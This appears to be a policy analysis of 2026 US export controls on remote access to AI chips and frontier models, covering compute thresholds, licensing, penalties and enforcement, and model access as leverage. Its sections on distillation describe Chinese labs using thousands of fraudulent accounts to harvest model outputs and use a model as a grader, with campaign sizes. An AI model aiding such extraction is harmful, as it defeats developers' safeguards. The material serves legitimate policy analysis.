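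Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), whether in one data center or across several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. The Japanese company therefore can't avoid the rule by putting half the subsidiary's chips in Nagoya and running both sites as one.

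If the subsidiary becomes a customer only a year after the chips reach Osaka, the seller has done nothing wrong. The Japanese company must then get the license itself, even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export, because BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Japan. It also needs a license if the chips came inside a foreign-made server. Foreign products are usually exempt from the EAR if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of their value, but § 744.24 removes that exemption.

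The rule does not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and moving a chip from an American factory to a data center in Virginia is none of these. So the Singapore subsidiary may need its Japanese supplier to get a license for 1,000 chips in Osaka but could rent the same number in Virginia, unless another restriction applied. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) cites a perceived gap of this kind in BIS's powers as one reason the House passed that bill.

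Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers' owners. BIS tells them to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This test is broader than the one for the license requirement, which depends only on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. A data center is supposed to find out about a 40 percent Chinese stake in a customer even if the stake triggers no license requirement.

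The license requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese shopping company can therefore rent thousands of chips in Osaka to recommend products. The exemption is sensible but hard to police, because the same chips can also train a language model, and the data center may have only the company's word for how it is using them.

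A data center that was already serving such customers before the rule came out must obtain a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The threat is perhaps more effective than it sounds, since a data center that can't import new chips will soon fall behind its competitors. BIS reviews all these applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban, but BIS could make it nearly one by refusing most of them.

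A second part of the rule applies to five countries where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips there, no matter who the data center's customers are. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This gives American cloud companies an advantage in those countries, because a local competitor to Amazon in Singapore, for example, has to wait for a license that Amazon doesn't need.

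### What the threshold amounts to

An Nvidia H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3 chips

A customer stays under the limit with up to 758 H100s, but would reach it with about 571 chips of just under 21,000 TPP each.

A training run never uses chips at their full speed. If 758 H100s work at 40 percent of their peak for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform:

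758 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10⁶) = 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is roughly a fortieth of 10²⁶, the number of operations at which the 2025 control on model weights began to apply. At the same pace, the cluster would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Even training Model B, the invented model with 400 billion parameters that fell well below the 2025 threshold, would take nearly four years. So a customer under the limit can adapt an existing model or train a modest one, but can't train a frontier model quickly enough to be useful.

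BIS set the limit this low partly because it is concerned about "training or running" advanced models, and running one takes far less computing. How many words could the same cluster produce? Suppose it runs a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. Chips usually work less efficiently when they write answers than when they train, because they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so assume 10 percent of peak:

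758 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = about 375,000 tokens a second

That is about 32 billion tokens a day, enough for about 3 million ordinary users at 10,000 tokens each or about 3,200 programming agents at 10 million each. With a model ten times as large, the cluster would serve a tenth as many, and better software might let it serve several times more. Either way, a company can run a substantial AI service without crossing the threshold.

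The linked-data-center provision helps much more against training than against this kind of use. Unlike chips that answer separate questions, chips that train one model must constantly exchange results, so they need the sort of connection that makes data centers linked. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and send each user's question to whichever was free. It is unclear whether BIS would add these rentals together, but by Morrison Foerster's description the ten sites would not be linked.

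TPP also measures the size of a cluster, not how much work it does. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for one day crosses the threshold, though at 40 percent of peak the chips perform only 1.7 × 10²³ operations. A customer that rents 700 for a year performs about fifty times as many operations but stays below the threshold. Heim and Egan's 2023 proposal counted total operations instead, which corresponds better to what a customer can train. But cluster size is more practical, because a provider knows it when it signs the contract and doesn't have to keep a running total of operations or guess how long the customer will stay.

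It is also unclear whose computing power a data center has to count. The preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Twenty unrelated Chinese customers renting 50 H100s each would be far below the limit individually but over it together. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method for totaling computing power key subjects for comments, and suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve D:5 customers from the rest.

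### Does selling a model's answers count as providing computing power?

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary pays for answers from an American model that runs on chips in Osaka, instead of renting the chips. The chips process the subsidiary's requests, but the subsidiary cannot choose what software they run.

Several phrases in the rule could cover inference. The rule applies to "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, and BIS says it wants to limit both the training and the running of advanced models. In a January 2026 rule on chip licenses, BIS also used the phrase "Infrastructure as a Service (including AI model training and inference)", which suggests that it considers inference part of what cloud providers sell.

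The opposing arguments are at least as good. BIS says the November rule limits Chinese companies' ability "to access significant volumes of advanced SI semiconductors remotely", and someone who asks a chatbot for a translation does not have access to a semiconductor in any ordinary sense. The phrase about inference may refer only to customers who run their own models on rented machines. BIS's 2014 opinion on hosted software also supports this reading.

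In 2025, BIS said explicitly when it was not restricting API access, but its summary of the November rule contains no such assurance. BIS has published an FAQ about the rule, and a provider that is still unsure can ask for an advisory opinion. Until BIS or a court settles the point, it is safer for a provider to assume that selling model answers in very large volumes might be covered.

The uncertainty will not matter in most cases, because a customer would have to buy about 32 billion tokens a day, on the assumptions above, to use 12,000,000 TPP. Someone who collects a million 1,000-token answers a day to train a rival model uses one billion tokens, which keeps about 23 H100s busy. Even on the broadest reading, § 744.24 would do little to prevent distillation unless BIS added together all of a data center's Chinese customers. A popular model with many users at Chinese companies could then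 exceed the limit.

### What a license to sell chips to China requires

BIS has more detailed rules for data centers in China itself. In January 2026, it agreed in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) to consider sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. In return, the seller must find out a good deal about who will use the chips.

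Suppose Nvidia wants to sell H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. As part of the application, it must give BIS:

- a description of how the Shanghai company checks its customers and keeps out military and other forbidden users
- a list of the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there
- a description of the data center's physical security

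For a Shanghai cloud company, the list of remote users may be nearly its whole customer list, which companies don't usually give to a supplier, let alone a foreign government. The list will also soon be out of date, because the rule asks for the "intended" users when the seller applies, and a cloud company gains and loses customers all the time.

If the Shanghai company rents out the chips, Nvidia also has to verify what that company and its customers will do with the models they train. The company and its customers may not pass the weights to anyone not named in the license application unless BIS agrees, and they may not give a forbidden user remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips. BIS imposed these terms while it was not enforcing its general control on model weights. It can therefore use a chip license to restrict both weights and remote use without first deciding whether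 remote use is an export.

These conditions depend on promises passed up a chain, from the cloud company's customers to the company, from the company to Nvidia, and from Nvidia to BIS. Under the rule, BIS will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of what applicants certify, by any methods it thinks appropriate, but checking a customer list in Shanghai would be hard without China's cooperation. An American laboratory must test the chips before export, but this checks only the hardware. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports a heated debate about whether the conditions are too weak or so strict that they make sales practically impossible. Both could be true, since strict conditions may deter honest buyers while doing little to restrain dishonest ones.

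Under the January rule, BIS reviews an H200 shipment to a Chinese company in Shanghai case by case, but it presumes that it will refuse the same shipment to that company's subsidiary in Singapore. This is odd because American officials would find it easier to inspect the chips in Singapore.

### The May guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad

The rule about such subsidiaries dates from November 2023, but by early 2026 some exporters were asking whether it still applied. BIS had moved it into a different part of the EAR in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

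On May 31, 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not dropped the license requirement. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) describes the requirement as "fully in force", so an exporter still has to check the buyer's chain of ownership, even if the buyer's address is in Singapore or Paris.

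BIS also let genuine data center operators that otherwise followed the EAR keep using and servicing chips they already had, until it told them otherwise. This was probably necessary, because some of them may have installed the chips believing that BIS had suspended the rule. BIS had caused this confusion by announcing in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which remained in effect.

The older guidance applies when the data center belongs to a Chinese company. Its example is a cloud provider headquartered in China that operates in another country (Bureau of Industry and Security). The November rule applies when a Chinese company is the customer and the data center belongs to someone else, such as the Japanese company in Osaka.

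BIS may not see the boundary so clearly, since Morrison Foerster think some of its statements in the November rule about whether earlier deployments were legal are open to challenge. The dispute is probably about what "for" means. The older control covers chips sent abroad "for" a Chinese-owned company, and BIS might argue that chips the Japanese company bought for a single Chinese tenant were for that tenant from the start. The company could reply that BIS had told cloud providers since 2009 that they were not exporting anything. If BIS won, it could penalize arrangements that began well before November 2026.

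### Who is liable when a cloud provider sells a developer's model?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models that other companies developed. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary buys access to an Anthropic model through Amazon, and the model runs in an Amazon data center in Tokyo. Several companies help deliver each answer, and each company controls a different part of the process.

| Company | What it controls | How it could break the rules |
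|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The shipment to Tokyo | Ships the chips without a license, knowing that a restricted customer will use more than the threshold |
| Cloud provider | The chips, and usually the customer's account | Starts serving such a customer without a license |
| AI developer | The model, its weights and its guardrails | Exports something controlled, or knowingly helps someone else to break the rules |
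| Reseller | The relationship with the final customer | Hides the customer's parent company |

If a model's answers count as computing power under § 744.24, Amazon is the company most clearly at risk. BIS requires the data center's owner or operator, or another party that makes the transfer, to get a license. Amazon runs the chips and can see how much the subsidiary buys. Anthropic may not know that the subsidiary is a customer.

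If an answer contains controlled technology, such as the etcher code, it is less clear who the exporter is. Just Security argues that it is the company that can decide what leaves the country. Anthropic trained the model and decides what its guardrails block, while Amazon runs the model and sends the answer. Each could reasonably say that the other was better placed to prevent the export, since Anthropic knows more about what the model might write and Amazon knows more about who will read it. It would be fairer to make each company responsible for what it can check than to hold either responsible for everything, but BIS has not published such a rule.

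An order like the one in June, sent as a letter to Anthropic, does not by its own terms stop Amazon from running its copy of the model. Amazon would still be unwise to continue, because the EAR forbid anyone to cause or aid a violation, or to deal in an item knowing that a violation involving it has happened or is about to happen. In June the cloud services also lost the two models, so nobody had to test whether a provider could keep running them.

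The cloud provider and the developer can agree by contract that one will reimburse the other for a penalty, but they can't decide which of them the government will pursue. The contract can also require the provider to check who owns its customers, or the developer to switch off a model on request. These terms may matter more in practice than arguing over which company is the exporter.

### Penalties and past cases

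Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can impose a civil penalty of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation. It can also take away a company's right to export. For a willful violation, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

"Twice the value of the transaction" is easy to calculate when a company ships a machine, but harder for a cloud service. If an H100 costs $30,000 to buy and $2 an hour to rent, 758 chips would be worth about $23 million, and the maximum penalty would be about $45 million. Renting them out for 90 days would bring in about $3.3 million, and twice that is about $6.5 million. Since § 744.24 requires a license for the transfer of the chips, BIS could argue for the larger figure, and the provider would risk a penalty many times its income from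 the customer.

BIS has recently shown that it will demand the maximum penalty. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing machines, agreed to pay about $252 million and must conduct two audits of its compliance program. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) explains that the company had made 56 unlawful shipments, worth about $126 million, to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026) calls the penalty the second-highest that BIS has ever imposed in a case it brought alone. Applied Materials was penalized even though the shipments went through its Korean subsidiary, so a cloud provider that serves Chinese customers from a third country may not be protected either.

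A month earlier, Exyte, a German engineering company, had paid a much smaller penalty. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, Exyte's Shanghai affiliate admitted to illegally causing the transfer of about $2.8 million of semiconductor-related goods, and BIS fined Exyte $1.5 million, about a quarter of the maximum. The case matters for data centers because a foreign parent company had to pay for transfers its affiliate caused inside China.

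Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, reads these settlements and one other as evidence that BIS pursues companies for flawed legal interpretations and poor recordkeeping as well as for deliberate evasion. A provider that relies on a narrow reading of "computing power" could therefore face a penalty if BIS rejects that reading. But the Applied Materials and Exyte cases involved physical equipment, which, unlike cloud access, leaves shipping records. Both cases also took a long time to resolve. Kharon (2026), a research firm, describes the penalties of early 2026 as the result of long investigations, nearly all of them about SMIC, which BIS added to the Entity List in 2020. If cloud cases take as long, a provider that breaks the November rule now might not be penalized until the 2030s.

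### How BIS can find violations

BIS can inspect chips abroad, but an inspector who visited the data center near Osaka could confirm only that the chips are in their racks. To find out who is using them, the inspector would need the contracts, the billing records and information about who owns each customer. The Japanese company has the contracts and billing records but may not have the ownership information.

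BIS therefore relies heavily on what companies tell it. License applications name customers, exporters to the five higher-risk countries file reports, and companies that discover their own violations can disclose them in the hope of a lower penalty. These methods work best on companies that want to obey, because a provider that is hiding a Chinese customer will not name it in an application or report.

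Federal law restricts what a cloud provider may tell the government about its customers, so a provider that suspects a Chinese military laboratory of using its chips may fear that reporting it would be illegal. Two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026. According to IANS' *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), the bill would let providers tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers linked to American adversaries.

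The provision that IANS describes would permit providers to report but not require it, although one of the bill's sponsors, Representative John Moolenaar, said the bill would "require" them to protect national security by verifying their users' identities. Permission would still help honest providers by removing their legal worry about reporting. But it gives careless providers no reason to look for suspicious activity, and it could tempt nervous ones to report customers just for being Chinese. The bill would do more good if it set a standard for what counts as suspicious.

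Competitors, former employees and journalists can also expose large violations, and a large cluster is hard to hide. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China could have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million. A million H100s is more than 1,300 times the threshold. If most of them are in clusters of 10,000 or more, the size that matters for frontier training, BIS would have at most about a hundred sites to watch. Even a small agency could probably do that, though it could not watch every rental of 800 chips.

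BIS also wants help from other governments. It warns in the rule that the Commerce Department will look for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists possible consequences, including import restrictions and stricter chip licensing. The threat may persuade a government to inspect its own data centers, which it can do far more easily than American officials can. But it may also offend governments whose cooperation BIS needs.

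Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that after heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown, BIS processed license applications more slowly and communicated less with the public. The November rule gives BIS a new class of applications, many of them due for a decision within 90 days. If BIS is late, a data center that applied promptly must either cut off customers or risk losing its future supply of chips. BIS could avoid this by letting applicants keep serving those customers until it decides.

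The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This may make the rule harder to interpret, because the officials who must now answer companies' questions about linked data centers and indirect access may not be the ones who wrote it.

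### Paperwork and objections

BIS's official estimates of paperwork are very small. For the January rule on sales to China, it expected 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work in total. That is 17 minutes per application, although BIS's own figure for filling in the form is 29.7 minutes. Neither number can include the time it takes to obtain a Shanghai company's customer list, describe the company's identity checks and security, or show that the sale will not delay any American order, which could easily take a seller weeks.

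Cloud companies have complained about such costs before. When the government proposed making all providers identify foreign customers, i2Coalition pointed out in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses. The November rule largely addresses that concern, because a small web host has far fewer than 758 H100s. The cost falls on companies that own at least tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips and can afford lawyers.

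Foreign governments have a different complaint, which is that the Remote Access Security Act would give Washington sweeping power over a service that crosses borders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy research institute, reported in May that both they and industry groups were resisting the Act for this reason. The same objection applies to the November rule. When a Japanese company rents machines in Osaka to a company in Singapore, both governments may think that they, not Washington, should regulate the deal. The American answer is that the chips were sold with conditions and that a buyer who dislikes them can buy chips elsewhere, but this holds only while the alternatives are worse.

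Companies can raise these objections in comments until January 19, but the deadline for existing services comes 29 days later. BIS would have to move unusually fast to change the threshold or explain how to count customers before then, so data centers will probably have to apply for licenses or drop their Chinese customers under the rule as it stands.

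## Does withholding access slow rivals, and what does it cost the country that does it?

A government might withhold a model to keep a rival weak, or it might offer access in return for something it wants. Only the second is leverage, meaning the power to change what another country does. A threat to cut off access works only on a country that already has it.

### The argument for leverage

The argument that frontier models give the United States this power makes four claims:

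1. The best models are American.
2. Rivals gain a lot from using them.
3. The United States can cut off that use.
4. Whatever rivals would use instead is worse by enough to matter.

The argument holds only if all four are true. Even then, Washington has less leverage over China than over its own allies. Anthropic already excludes Chinese customers, so an export order would not remove any access the Shanghai engineer has under Anthropic's terms. The French bank is allowed to use the models and may have built software that depends on them. A threat to end access would therefore worry France much more than China. Washington could still bargain with China by offering access, but only if it was willing to let Chinese companies use the models.

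### How large is the American lead?

People usually measure the American lead in months, counting from when an American model first reached a given test score to when a Chinese model matched it.

The most useful recent estimate comes from researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, who in October 2026 put their lag behind the top American models at roughly three to six months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The article does not explain how the estimate became known or which tests it was based on. Still, researchers have little reason to exaggerate their own lag in an internal estimate, so it is fairly good evidence that the best models are American.

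A single figure for the lag behind frontier models can hide large differences between tasks. In June, RUSI described the commonly quoted lag of some months as poorly supported. It said some open-weight models were closing in on the frontier in tests of hacking ability, but closed models kept an advantage in the hardest part, working out how to exploit a flaw. That would fit Anthropic's tests from the same month, in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on minor weaknesses but was not tested on harder ones.

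Developers' own comparisons need care too. In November the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that it performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If so, Z.ai can build a good model more cheaply, but a comparison by size does not show how many months it is behind Anthropic or OpenAI.

Release dates can also make the American lead look shorter than it is. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month before its limited release in June. Unless Chinese developers hold their models back for as long, the American lead was then at least a month longer than the release dates suggest.

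A lead of a few months matters more when models are improving faster. Suppose the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every *d* months. A rival *L* months behind can then complete tasks that are shorter by a factor of 2^(L/d). If the doubling takes six months, a six-month lag means tasks half as long, and a nine-month lag means tasks about a third as long (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8). If progress speeds up and the doubling takes only three months, the same nine-month lag means tasks an eighth as long.

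### What Chinese labs have taken through APIs

Distillation is the best-documented way rivals use American models. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' outputs in coordinated campaigns, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. OpenAI has since said that users linked to Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes Kimi, tried to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

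Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives detailed counts for three labs. Lawfare describes a later accusation against Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives newer figures for Alibaba.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
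| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three labs |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap, and together they suggest that the traffic grew sharply. The earlier count averages 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day until the end of July. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace or Anthropic later recognized traffic it had missed, and in both cases a great deal got past the company's defenses.

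By September, Anthropic had also linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, about seven times the February figure. The News International reports a total of nearly 200 million exchanges for Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, account data and other technical evidence, that some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that industry partners saw some of the same activity. That is a reasonable way to trace a campaign, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

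The replies so far do not address the evidence in detail. Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters in June or September. China's Commerce Ministry said that American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who calls the charge a "kick away the ladder" tactic and points out that the whole industry uses distillation.

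Anthropic's complaint is that the labs used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers without permission. Tian is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and Anthropic accepts this, but that does not rebut the complaint.

These figures cast doubt on the claim that the United States can cut off access. All these exchanges took place even though Anthropic already barred Chinese companies. An export control would have added legal penalties, but mostly for Anthropic, which was already trying to keep those companies out.

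The June order in particular would have stopped very little of this. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and fraud to distillation. Only one of its cases, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The others used Anthropic's less capable models, which stayed online while the order was in force. This suggests that rivals get much of what they want from models that nobody has proposed to withdraw. It doesn't prove that Fable was safe to sell, because Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples and Fable was available for only about two months of the period.

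### How much do the answers help?

A lab can train its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. It can also have the stronger model write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Or it can have the stronger model grade those attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, which is one reason its 150,000 exchanges may have been more useful than one would expect from such a small number.

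Even the largest campaign produces little text compared with a model's training data. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded a 1,000-token answer, the total would be 151 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the 20 trillion used to train Model A, the invented model from the discussion of the weights control. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $1.5 million.

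A developer may spend years on experiments before its model can plan a long programming task well, and each good answer then shows a competitor what the result should look like. A small, well-chosen set of such examples late in training can therefore improve a model much more than the same amount of ordinary text. Anthropic says the labs concentrated on its models' most distinctive abilities, including reasoning, programming and the use of software tools.

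Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, because a lab that mainly imitates another company's model has to wait for that model to exist. But the lab can start imitating it soon after release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic argues that Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It has not published a measurement to support this. A good test would be to train two copies of a model, one with answers collected from American models and one without, and compare them.

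The DeepSeek estimate comes closest to quantifying how much losing access would slow a rival. The researchers reportedly expected their lag to grow to nine months if they could no longer distill at all. On that estimate, distillation shortens their lag by three to six months. The estimate may not apply to labs that distill more or less heavily.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to copying other models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. A person familiar with the company said the safeguards had slowed its work. Moonshot's switch also suggests that the answers it gets from these models are useful.

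The move also shows the weakness of leaving the defense to individual companies. If two developers block a lab and two others offer models that are nearly as good, the lab loses some time but keeps most of the benefit. A legal rule that bound every American developer could prevent this if the safeguards worked equally well at all of them. But OpenAI and Anthropic slowed Moonshot down without excluding all foreigners. They used safeguards aimed at distillation, which presumably did not affect the French bank.

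### Losing answers and losing chips

In November 2026, Chinese labs faced two separate problems. American developers were getting better at blocking distillation, and the new rule on rented chips threatened the computing power the labs use for training. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats them as a combined pressure, but only the loss of distillation is evidence about the effect of withholding a model.

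The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies, describes both kinds of harm. With the reports from Constantin and The News International, it gives this picture:

| Lab | From tougher blocks on distillation | From losing rented chips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its November release, partly for this reason | Release could slip from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later |
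| Moonshot | Slower work; a move to Google's and Meta's models | Time between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more |
| DeepSeek | Lag could grow from three to six months to nine | No reported estimate |

Moonshot's forecast describes a complete loss of computing power abroad. The company is especially exposed because it rents most of its training compute there. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites The Information's finding that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3, the company's previous flagship. Its successor, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has already canceled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center.

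If Moonshot released a flagship model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest one would be six months old on average instead of three. Its average lag behind the American frontier would therefore grow by only about three months, provided each new model still arrived as close to the frontier as before. Just before a release, it would be six months further behind. The effect would be larger if the chip shortage also made each model worse.

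The rule does not forbid every rental, so a complete cutoff is the worst case. Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent chips in Europe, although the license requirement applies there too, and it plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less exposed because it has begun to use a data center of its own that runs on Chinese chips.

Chinese companies may also be able to buy the computing power they can no longer rent. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January policy on H200s would let them buy just under a million of these chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If enough sales went through, Washington would have stopped Chinese companies from renting American chips while supplying them with such chips through sales.

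The Chinese government may prevent that itself. Tang and Tran mention reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio. Such a rule would protect Chinese chipmakers but leave Moonshot short of computing power for longer.

Chip controls and limits on model access can reinforce each other. A lab that has collected millions of a model's answers still needs chips to train on them, and a lab that can't collect answers needs more chips to find the same methods by experiment. If both measures work, the combined delay could be longer than the sum of the separate delays, because each measure removes the best way of coping with the other.

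The rule on chips also has costs for companies outside China. The Indonesian data center lost a customer, and The Business Times reports that data centers in Asia have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The rent for an Nvidia B300 chip has fallen from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, which hurts owners and helps renters, though the drop may have other causes. The News International reports that Nvidia stopped shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, so the American company is losing those sales, at least until licenses arrive.

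### Can customers switch to another model?

A model that is six months behind is good enough for some customers but not for others. The Toronto company translates contracts, and a model that did this well in the spring will still do it well in the autumn. The company could switch to a Chinese open-weight model on rented machines in Canada and probably lose very little. The French bank wants to find weaknesses in its software before criminals do. If criminals have the newest model and the bank has last spring's, the criminals are more likely to find those weaknesses first.

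Withholding a frontier model hurts most in work that requires the newest abilities, such as security and advanced research. Most business uses don't require them. Controlling access to ordinary models gives Washington little leverage over customers who can accept a slightly older one, and those customers are the easiest for a foreign competitor to win.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that customers are already moving to Chinese models, citing traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers. They say Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of that traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, with roughly 61 percent of usage "among the top models".

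The figure describes a narrow group. Software developers use a service like OpenRouter when they want to compare models or switch between them easily, so its customers are probably more sensitive to price than most. The figure leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and people who use those companies' apps or run open-weight models on their own machines. Graylin and Rosenwasser also don't specify how many models count as "top" or which month the figure covers.

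Tokens are not money, either. Suppose the Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token as the others. With 61 percent of the tokens, they would receive only about 14 percent of the spending:

(61 × 0.1) ÷ (61 × 0.1 + 39 × 1) = 6.1 ÷ 45.1 = 0.135

The 61 percent figure supports the claim that switching is easy. Many developers with a free choice already find Chinese models good enough for a large part of their work. The figure does not show that 61 percent of AI users, or even of American companies' potential customers, have chosen Chinese models. The June order cannot explain most of the growth, which must have come earlier for the models to hold a majority by the time Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote on July 1.

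### How competitors and allies reacted in June

Competitors saw an opportunity at once. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with a license that lets anyone download and run it, and advertised access without borders. Sakana, a Japanese AI lab, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

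Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. The order could plausibly have prompted the slogans, but a large model takes more than a day to train and test, so Z.ai must already have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready. The order gave these developers a better sales pitch for products they were going to release anyway.

European politicians reached the same conclusion as the advertisers. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to CEPA. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. She wanted Europe to reserve its data and market mainly for European technology. Such a policy would cost American companies far more than 18 days of lost sales.

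Before the order, the Commission had already announced its plan to reduce dependence on American chips, cloud services and models, so the order strengthened an existing policy. RUSI reports a similar project in Britain, where a group of companies including BAE Systems plans the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI doubts that such projects can make a country fully independent. Britain would still need chips, and the best ones contain American technology.

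Other countries had also begun to build their own models before June. RUSI mentions projects in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, as well as Sarvam, an Indian developer. Sarvam is therefore not evidence that India reacted to the order. Singapore's national program builds on Qwen. RUSI predicts that restrictions on American models will push more countries toward open-weight models, even if these are somewhat less capable.

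Some of the pressure came from American companies. Palantir, a defense contractor, published a post urging customers around the world to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Microsoft had promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. That promise may reassure the French bank, but a lawsuit takes months, and Anthropic shut down its models within hours.

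Neither CEPA nor Graylin and Rosenwasser report how many customers left American providers. Public complaints are a poor guide. A company can condemn American unreliability and still keep its subscription, because switching is expensive and the American product is better.

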